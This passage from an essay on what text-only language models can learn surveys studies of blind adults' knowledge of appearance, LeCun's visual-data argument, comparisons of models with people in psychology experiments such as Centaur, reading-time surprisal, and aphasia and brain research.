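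Researchers in Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University have tested how much people can learn from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave cards with animal names, in Braille or print, to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants ordered some animals by size and height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

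For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of blind people and the share of sighted people who put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that blind and sighted people agreed completely about which pairs were most alike. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using an index that is higher when people describe the piles in fewer words and agree on which words to use.

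| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape and least about colour. Sighted people made a white pile with the polar bear, the sheep and the swan, for example, but the blind participants' sorting showed no such group. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour, because nearly all the sighted participants labelled their colour piles with the same one or two words. Their labels for shapes were long and varied from person to person.

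Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out most of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds and that birds have wings and feathers can infer what a robin has without hearing one described. The differences between blind and sighted people's answers support this explanation. Asked whether animals have skin, fur, feathers or scales, 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur and 50% said that hippos do, which is a sensible guess about a land mammal. More than 95% of sighted participants said skin. For sharks, 55% of the blind participants said scales, a reasonable inference about a fish, while 75% of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

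In another task, participants picked which of three animals, a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, differed most in shape from the other two. Most sighted people picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long legs and necks. Most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

This sort of inference works better for broad groups than for individual animals. Blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears larger than cows.

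The result on colour has other possible explanations. Blind people have felt round things, so they understand "round" in a way they can't understand "white". Locke made this argument, and Kim and colleagues couldn't fully rule it out. People may also talk less about the colours of animals than about their other features. The researchers knew of no evidence for this, but speakers have little reason to say that a swan is white when everyone can see it.

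### Knowing how colour works

Blind people can understand a good deal about colour even when they are unsure what colour a particular thing is. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought this was more likely for two stop signs than for two cars, because a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. But in this line of work, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted ones did.

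The researchers also made up objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb, so that nobody could answer from memory (The Brighter Side of News, *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way*). Blind and sighted people made the same judgements about whether another object of the same kind would have the same colour.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various objects have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours served a purpose for only one object in each pair. Blind participants' guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72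 for other sighted people. Both groups guessed more colours for the objects where many colours served a purpose, by about the same margin. When explaining their guesses for the fairy-tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention.

But people can know a visual fact without using it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

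### Why blind people are an imperfect parallel

A blind adult who knows nothing about hippos has still felt how a dog's fur differs from her own skin. She knows texture and shape from touch, and only has to learn which ones a hippo has. She can also move around, handle things to see what happens, and ask someone when she is puzzled. A text-only model is more like Bender and Koller's octopus, which knew about the islands only through messages.

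Touch seems to matter to what blind people know. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects people don't handle, but the two groups didn't differ for objects people do handle. Brains may also come with some organisation that doesn't depend on sight. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found specialised responses to living things in people born blind, even though they judged the similarity of birds and mammals differently from sighted people.

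Language models learn from far more language than people do. Dwarkesh estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion has had 100,000 times as many, so it can learn facts that people rarely mention. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls. Smaller models are less reliable, and some give green for bananas, because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual.

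A model may get the colours of animals right because its training text stated them, so its success doesn't show that it reasons about them as blind people do.

### Colour, places and the senses in language models

Early studies looked for the structure of the sensory world in models that had seen only text. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the relations between colour words inside language models with how different the colours look. The two corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model could thus learn from text that red is closer to orange than to green. But as with the swapped "left" and "right", getting the relations right doesn't show what red looks like.

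In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the activity of Llama 2 models as the models processed place names. The probes could predict approximate latitude and longitude, although the models had learned from text alone. Text contains many clues to location, from travel writing to tables of coordinates, which helps explain the result.

Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli were, giving the stimuli as text. The answers correlated with people's in all six areas. They reproduced the colour wheel, and the spiral in which notes an octave apart sound alike. (Textbooks describe both, so a model might have learned them from accounts of perception instead of piecing them together from everyday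 remarks.)

Hauptman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 their question about colours. Its guesses had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants, and it also guessed more colours for objects for which colours are useful. Some of its guesses were odd, such as the one for scrapbooking tape, which was 4.75 standard deviations above its average. People's guesses for the tape were close to their own average.

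Its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which is what a sighted person might say. The model that wrote "fracture" without seeing an X-ray also wrote what someone who had seen one might say.

GPT-4 is a doubtful example of a text-only model. Hauptman and colleagues say the version they used was trained exclusively on text, but Marjieh and colleagues say GPT-4 was trained on images as well. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could accept images, and a version that accepts only text may still have learned from images. The results for Llama 2 and for the models that Abdou and colleagues tested are safer evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues also found that training on images didn't necessarily make GPT-4 better on the visual tests.

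### From emotions to muscles

Xu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked language models for the same ratings that people had already given about 4,400 words in two large surveys, and compared the models' answers with people's. Some ratings concerned properties such as how pleasant or how concrete a thing is. Others concerned how strongly people experience it through each sense, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands, mouth or feet.

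The models matched people most closely on properties that don't involve the senses or movement, less closely on sensory properties, and least closely on those related to actions. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the dimensions related to vision. These models may also differ from text-only ones in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. But if those differences had produced a general improvement, it wouldn't obviously be larger for vision.

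*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, suggests that a model might be able to form humanlike concepts with access to only some of the senses. Blind people's knowledge of things they have never seen gives this some support. The weak match on actions may partly reflect what people leave out when they write, since a sentence about kicking a ball seldom mentions the foot.

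These ratings measure how closely a model's answers match people's. A model can't smell, so to rate how strongly a rose smells, it has to predict what people would say, and predicting well doesn't make the smell part of its concept of a rose. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including recent frontier ones, less directly, by repeating experiments in which people list the properties that a concept brings to mind. People connect even abstract nouns with bodily sensations, emotions and social situations, and the models' answers differed greatly and consistently from theirs.

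This need not conflict with the good match that Xu and colleagues found for non-sensory properties, because ratings cover one property at a time, while lists show which properties come up unprompted. The researchers also found features related to sensation, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so a model can evidently hold some of this information without using it as people do.

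### Learning to see from text

What a text-only model learns may help it with visual tasks once developers connect it to images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) tested this in more than 100 controlled experiments. The researchers varied the text that language models learned from, then added an image-processing component and trained the combination on visual tasks. They could then compare the finished systems to see what the text had contributed.

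They found that learning from text contributed separately to perception and to reasoning about images. The reasoning ability came mostly from text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving as the models learned from more of that text. This loosely resembles the findings on blind adults, whose knowledge of how things look seems to come more from inference than from descriptions. But the models had trained on images before the tests, so the experiments show that text prepares a model for sight but don't show that text can replace sight.

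*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers connected a vision model and a language model by training only a linear map from one to the other, leaving both models unchanged. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. A map that simple would be of little use if the two models represented the world in unrelated ways.

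### Do text and image models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, because pictures and text both reflect the same world. They tested this with captioned pictures. If a vision model placed a picture of a beach near one of a harbour, for example, they checked whether a language model also placed the two captions near each other. The larger the models were, the more closely their groupings matched.

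The best agreement score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that words and pictures don't carry all the same information. A description can't fully convey a solar eclipse, for example, nor can a picture convey a belief in free speech.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes further by testing how representations affect a model's output. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's. The same rotation worked approximately for the other words.

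They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model changed its answer about which object was in the picture, but only for that region. This is stronger evidence than similar distances, because the text-only model's direction had the right effect in the second model. However, the second model had learned from text as well as images, so some of the agreement may come from both models having learned from language.

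Text can give a model much of the pattern of relations among things, but the researchers had to supply matching words to find the rotation that lined this pattern up with another model's. The same rotation also aligned words they hadn't supplied. If this result holds more widely, a model might need only a modest number of connections to the world to ground many of its words.

### LeCun's calculation

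Yann LeCun, whose objection about long texts came up earlier, argues that text contains far too little information to produce human-level intelligence. He compares the text that a large model trains on with what a child sees by the age of four. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese report on a clip from one of his interviews, gives these figures:

- Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to about 100.
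- Sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes.

A four-year-old has thus taken in about as much data by eye as the largest models take in from nearly all public text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI. (Brown University (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue an alternative.)

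LeCun's estimates of how a young child's visual input compares in size with a language model's training text have changed. In a 2023 post quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, he put a two-year-old's visual input at 30 times the text. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he put a four-year-old's at about 50 times. Both times, he assumed that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports a later version that uses one byte per second for each nerve fibre, a tenth of the 2023 figure. Training sets had also grown, and the ratio fell to about one.

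LeCun's conclusion stayed the same throughout, so it can't depend much on the ratio. The supply of text may also be larger than he assumes. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. At three bytes each, that would be 900 terabytes, about eight times what the four-year-old has seen.

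Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw byte rate meaningless because most of what people see is predictable. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's figures but learns almost nothing. Branwen notes that an image is usually equivalent to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At a thousand tokens per scene, a child who saw an entirely new scene every second for 16,000 hours would receive about 58 billion tokens, hundreds of times fewer than a large model gets from text.

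LeCun agrees that visual input is redundant, but says there is more to learn from video because of this redundancy. He has a point, since a learner can find patterns only in data that is partly predictable. A child who sees a ball roll behind a sofa and come out the other side learns that things persist out of sight. But the child learns much less from the hundredth ball than from the first, and neither the byte count nor Branwen's token count measures how much the child learns from each.

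Blind children are a more direct problem for the calculation. They miss all 115 terabytes, yet Branwen notes that blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Branwen also says that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks, but *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites work suggesting that blind people may understand difficult sentences better than sighted people do.

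So human intelligence doesn't require that much visual data. It might still require some experience of the physical world, which blind children get through touch, hearing and movement. LeCun could make this weaker claim instead, and studies of blind people can't refute it.

A byte of text also differs from a byte of sight because a writer has already chosen what to include. "The glass fell and smashed" takes 26 bytes, while two seconds of watching it happen would take 4 megabytes on LeCun's figures. Most of those megabytes record the surrounding kitchen, which hardly changed, but the rest record how the glass tipped, how fast it fell and where the pieces went, none of which is in the sentence.

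## Do language models behave like people in psychological experiments?

Psychologists can't watch people think, so they infer how people reach an answer from which questions they get right, what mistakes they make and how long they take. They have designed thousands of tasks for this purpose. Many of these tasks can be given in writing, so a researcher can give a language model the same instructions as a human participant and compare their answers.

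Mistakes are usually more revealing than correct answers because a faulty method tends to produce its own pattern of errors, as in Kulveit's subtraction example. If models and people fail on the same problems in the same way, the models may have learned something from the text about how people reason, as well as the conclusions they reach.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Many web pages discuss this puzzle, usually mentioning both answers, so a model could repeat either one from memory. Researchers therefore write new puzzles of the same kind, though a model may still recognise the pattern.

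Even on a new puzzle, the same answer can have different causes. Someone who says 10 cents has probably taken the first number that came to mind without checking it. A model might have learned to do something similar, or it might have learned that people tend to answer this sort of question this way.

### Believable conclusions and tempting answers

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would prove that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. Few people would accept that version. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; journal version 2024, with Andrew Lampinen as first author) compared people and language models on arguments like this and on two other kinds of logic problem.

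One of these was the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants say which cards they would turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, but people often pick A and 4. They do far better when the cards show drinks and ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Across the three kinds of problem, the models were also more accurate when the content supported the logic.

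Training on text encourages this behavior. In most writing, the statement after "therefore" is one the writer believes, and it is usually true, so "roses are flowers" is a likely continuation even when it doesn't follow from the premises. People's expectations about the world may affect their reasoning in a similar way, but a match between their answers and a model's can't establish that.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, gave a series of models new puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The smallest models mostly failed to give a sensible answer. Larger ones increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, presumably because a model has to read fairly well to make that mistake. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out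 steps. Post-training may have removed the error, but the ChatGPT models also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, can also exaggerate a human bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that chatbots favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers traced these biases to post-training.

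The length of a model's written chain of thought can be compared with the time people take on the same problem. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on seven kinds of reasoning task. People tended to take longer on problems where a model wrote more tokens, and the kinds of task that needed the most tokens were also the slowest for people. This similarity goes beyond copying answers, since ordinary text seldom records how long the writer took. But it is weak evidence that models and people follow the same steps, because a sum with more digits, for example, takes longer by almost any method.

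Psychologists also study conflict between quick and slow responses. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour, which is slower than reading the word. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that Chandra Sripada of the University of Michigan sees a similar division in language models, between automatic responses and ones that draw more deeply on the prompt. Sripada had assumed that evolution built this division into people, and was surprised that learning to predict words could produce anything like it.

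### Ten million human choices

Most of these studies use one type of task. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; final version in *Nature*, August 2025) tried to use a single model to predict behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including what each participant saw and chose on every trial. The collection covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices, mostly in learning and decision-making tasks, such as choosing between slot machines.

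The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta. They left Llama's weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new weights to make the participants' choices more probable, without regard to how well the model predicted the rest of the text. Because Centaur learned from recorded choices as well as ordinary writing, it isn't a test of what text alone can teach. Llama without the extra training is closer to one.

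For comparison, the researchers used cognitive models, which psychologists write by hand to describe how people do a particular task. A simple one for slot machines keeps an estimate of what each machine pays and updates it after every play:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (payout − old estimate)

Researchers fit *α*, the speed of learning, to people's choices. If the old estimate is 0.5, the machine pays 1 and *α* is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.75. The model usually picks the machine with the higher estimate.

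The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that weren't in the training data. One changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another added a third option to a choice between two, and another used logic questions, a subject they had deliberately left out of training. The scores are the average surprisal of people's choices, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

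| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice that people made a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 if it gave each one about 57%. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had a cognitive model. It also predicted people better than Llama in most of six further experiments, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one the difference was not statistically significant.

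Llama came close to the cognitive models on the familiar experiments, without any extra training on people's choices. It had apparently learned a fair amount about how people behave in these tasks from predicting text. Its input also included all of the participant's earlier choices, which gave it an advantage.

### How much came from the task

The record of earlier choices may explain a lot of Centaur's success too. Suppose a participant repeats her last choice 80% of the time. A program that knows nothing about the experiment, and always gives a repeat a probability of 0.8, would score

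−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

on her choices, which is better than the cognitive models' average in the table. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even when they removed the task altogether, and did worse than them in some other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

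Centaur's developers got a consistent result in two of their own experiments. When Centaur predicted each choice without the earlier ones as input, it matched the cognitive models but did not outperform them.

The comparison with cognitive models was also somewhat unfair to them. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out, psychologists normally fit a separate set of numbers for each person. The Centaur study fitted one set for everybody, while Centaur could pick up each participant's habits as it read. (A person's habits are still a real part of her behaviour, so a model that predicts them isn't cheating. But they may reveal little about how she does the task.)

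Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions in the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people learned which trees grow well in each of two gardens by accepting or rejecting them. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from some of the texts. From others they removed everything except the participants' choices. In a third set, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever the rest of the text said. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", which isn't the wording in the paper.)

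A person told to press J would do so, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks. It also beat them in all four without any instructions, and in two of the four when it saw only the choices. But it did best with the original text, so it had used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

Liu and Ding's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Even without its instructions, the garden task still included how leafy each tree was and how many points the participant would have earned by planting it, so Centaur could work out much of the task. And nobody in Centaur's training data had ever been told to press J, so training didn't penalise it for ignoring such an order. But Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a model of behaviour in any experiment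 that words can describe, and such a model has to respond to unusual instructions as people do.

### Predicting one choice and playing a whole game

A model can predict people's choices in a game well and still play the game badly itself. Namazova and colleagues show this with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People notice after several rounds and change machines. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time, because people change only once or twice. But if the program plays the game itself, it will stay with the first machine long after the swap.

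Centaur showed some of this weakness. It predicted choices in the game better than a chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but when the models played by themselves, Llama adapted to the swap more clearly than Centaur, which in some runs chose the same machine to the end. The choices Centaur predicted came from a simple learning program, not from people. This lends some support to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which argues that a system like Centaur will probably model any data with enough regularity, human or not, and so isn't a model of human cognition in particular.

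The researchers disagree about another task, in which people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. People with six choices are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they may be able to use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored similarly to people when it played by itself, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce this effect. The two teams summarised the choices differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

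In a third task, which wasn't in Centaur's training data, people sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did. It kept using the old rule after a change, and it also abandoned the right rule after finding it.

Other tests found that Centaur exceeded human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. It recalled far too many digits and responded at superhuman speeds, according to a news article in *Science* by O'Grady (2025). Someone who hears a list of digits has to hold them in memory, but a network that reads the list still has all of it in its input. *Centaur: A model without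 a theory* argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits on human thinking, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed slightly or the instructions are absurd. It adds that Centaur's developers never tested it severely, so it is unclear whether the model accounts for many of the effects that matter to psychological theory.

The same paper argues that even successful prediction wouldn't explain how people think. For example, Centaur reproduces the way people in the spaceship task divide into those who plan ahead and those who mostly repeat choices that were rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this result but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for that kind of planning. The similar choices therefore don't establish whether Centaur reaches them by the same process as people.

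Centaur's developers did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's results, but their paper had already partly addressed the complaint about explanation. It describes turning the model into a theory as the next step and gives an example of how Centaur could help. People had to choose between two products after reading ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break ties. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A rule that always gives some weight to both considerations fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, is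 simple enough for anyone to read.

Researchers are now automating this kind of work. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), programs based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro designed experiments, ran them on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories to explain the results. The paper reports that such theories can also hold for real people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from models like Centaur are often hard to tell from human data, but recommends continually checking them against new results from people, a precaution that Namazova's slot-machine results show is necessary.

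### Surprising words and slow readers

People read unexpected words more slowly than expected ones. Researchers measure this by tracking readers' eye movements or having readers press a key to reveal each word. They check how well a language model's surprisal predicts the delays. Each extra bit of surprisal adds roughly the same amount of reading time. If each bit added 3 milliseconds (a made-up figure), the model that gave "kettle" 7 bits by itself and 2 bits after "Maria wanted tea" would predict that people read the word 15 milliseconds faster after that sentence.

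Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared language models of different sizes on two collections of reading times in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023). The larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people took to read it, which suggests that better prediction doesn't make a model more like a reader. The larger models made particularly large errors on names. A reader slows down at the name of a minor politician she has never heard of, but a large model may have seen the name thousands of times and so underestimate the delay.

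A second paper by Oh and Schuler, also from 2023, found that models matched people's reading times best after training on about two billion tokens. By the estimate in the last section, that is ten times what a person hears and reads by adulthood, but thousands of times less than a large model is trained on. With more training, models move away from human expectations because they learn to predict rare words that people don't expect. This counts against the idea that a model must get steadily closer to human thinking as its loss falls, and it fits Yudkowsky's view that learning to predict text can take a network well beyond human ability.

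Larger models may still contain more humanlike expectations than their final output shows. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took predictions from the middle layers of larger models and found that they matched human reading data at least as well as smaller models' predictions did. The larger models therefore seem to form expectations similar to a reader's and then refine them further than a reader would. But the researchers searched many layers for the best match, and some layer may fit the data without doing what a reader's brain does.

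Richard Lewis, also at Michigan, studies how a model retrieves earlier words as it processes a sentence. A reader who reaches a verb must recall its subject, and a language model also computes how each word relates to the ones before it. Sutton reports that the models' retrieval patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do this. These patterns come closer than surprisal to showing whether models and people follow similar procedures, because they reflect how a model uses earlier words and not just how well it predicts the next one.

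Some reading delays have little to do with how probable a word is. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb, then get stuck at "fell" and have to work out that the sentence means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is in context, correctly predicts some delay in sentences like this but greatly underestimates its length. A model can process "fell" as an unlikely word without having to reinterpret the sentence as readers do.

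Writing also leaves out part of what people use to predict speech. In *Humans diverge from language models when predicting spoken language*, Botch and Finn had 300 people predict words in a story they either heard or read. The models' predictions were closer to the readers' than to the listeners', and the listeners predicted most accurately. The listeners could hear the speaker's rhythm and emphasis, which the written version doesn't record.

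### How one researcher approaches a problem

The tests so far compare models with people in general. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can learn how one particular person thinks in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. The main tests used 100 of these researchers, whose papers human annotators had processed. For each researcher, they set aside the papers on the most recent topic, gave a model the papers on earlier topics, and asked it to work through a problem from the most recent topic as the researcher would.

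A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, scored the results from 1 to 5. One score measured whether the answer started from the researcher's usual premises, such as a habit of tracing problems back to noisy data. The scores for two of the models were:

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing by any author | 3.03 | 4.16 |
| Papers by someone else | 2.74 | 4.08 |
| The author's earlier papers | 3.02 | 4.26 |
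| The author's papers on the new topic | 3.55 | 4.51 |
| The author's own reasoning on the problem | 3.77 | 4.64 |

The earlier papers did not raise Llama's score, although seeing the answer raised it by 0.74. They raised GPT-5.1's score by 0.10, about a fifth of the 0.48 it gained from seeing the answer, and hardly changed the scores for Qwen-3 and Gemini 2.5.

Gu and colleagues compare how models perform with the author's papers and with someone else's, and take the difference as evidence that models can imitate an individual's behaviour. But the author's papers did not change Llama's performance, and the difference arose only because someone else's papers made it worse. In three of the four models, the author's earlier papers helped most with avoiding methods that the author had criticised. That makes sense, because authors state their criticisms outright, while a model would have to infer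 their habits of thought from many examples.

Further training didn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained a single Llama model on all the authors' papers, its wording overlapped more with the real introductions (a standard measure rose from 22 to 28), but it became slightly worse at approaching problems as the authors did (its premise score fell from 3.03 to 2.81).

A model did the scoring, so these small differences may partly reflect its preferences. GPT-5.1 may have done well because the scorer comes from the same company, or because its training data included these well-known researchers' papers. But human judges reached a similar verdict. Three PhD students rated GPT-5.1's answers for 100 papers. When the model had only the author's earlier work, they judged that it had carried over the author's way of thinking in 2% of answers and had simply imitated the earlier research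 in 51%. The students agreed with one another only moderately.

An introduction is also an imperfect record of how someone thought. Authors write it after the work is finished, with advice from colleagues, and often present accidental findings as planned. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that revision and the conventions of the field shape introductions. A model might therefore fail here because the papers never recorded the person's approach.

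*Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines* (Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani, 2025) tested two small language models on essays from students whom psychologists had asked to write down whatever went through their minds, without editing it. The models read the first half of each essay and continued it, but their continuations had little in common with what the students wrote next. This result is hard to interpret, since a thought about missing a friend could lead almost anywhere, and the same student might have continued it differently an hour later. A fairer test would give the students' friends the same task and compare their continuations with the models'.

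### What passing the Turing test shows

In conversation, a model only has to say something that a person might say, rather than predict what a particular person would say. That helps explain how GPT-4.5 could pass Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test. If it claims to have a headache, the interrogator can't check, and a person who makes the same claim may be lying too. The interrogator compares only what the model and the person type, so the test measures a match in output.

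The scores also don't match the models' abilities, as the effect of the shy teenage persona showed. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, could write essays and solve mathematics problems, but it fooled interrogators in only 21% of its games, slightly less often than ELIZA, which has no information about the world to reason with.

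## Brains and model circuits compared

GPT-4o and ELIZA got similar scores in the Turing test by completely different means. To find out whether a model works the way a person does, researchers have to look inside both. Brain scans and brain injuries show which parts of the brain people need for a task. Researchers can alter a network's internal activity to find out which computations produce an answer.

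The comparison depends on what human thinking consists of, especially how much of it people do in words. Writing could be close to a transcript of people's reasoning if they reason in words. But if they reason in some other form and find the words afterwards, a model's training text contains mostly the results of that reasoning.

### Thinking without language

Brain damage, often from a stroke, can cause severe aphasia, a loss of the ability to use and understand language. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men had great difficulty with grammar, but they could still add, subtract, multiply and divide, and solve problems with brackets. In 3 × (4 + 2), the brackets determine which numbers belong together, much as grammar determines which words do. The men could evidently still handle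 this kind of structure in arithmetic, though not in sentences.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) brings together many such cases. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason logically, work out what caused something, find their way around and understand what another person believes. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that people don't need language for any kind of thinking tested so far, though they accept that an exception could turn up.

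Brain imaging also suggests that language and other kinds of thinking use largely separate brain areas. Researchers find the language areas in a healthy person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences are connected, lie mostly on the left side, and also respond when the person listens, speaks or writes. They show little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about someone else's beliefs, which rely on other parts of the brain.

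The language areas also show little activity when people read computer code, which instead engages a network that people use for many kinds of difficult problems. A language model learns both code and prose by predicting tokens, and its developers don't give it separate parts for the two.

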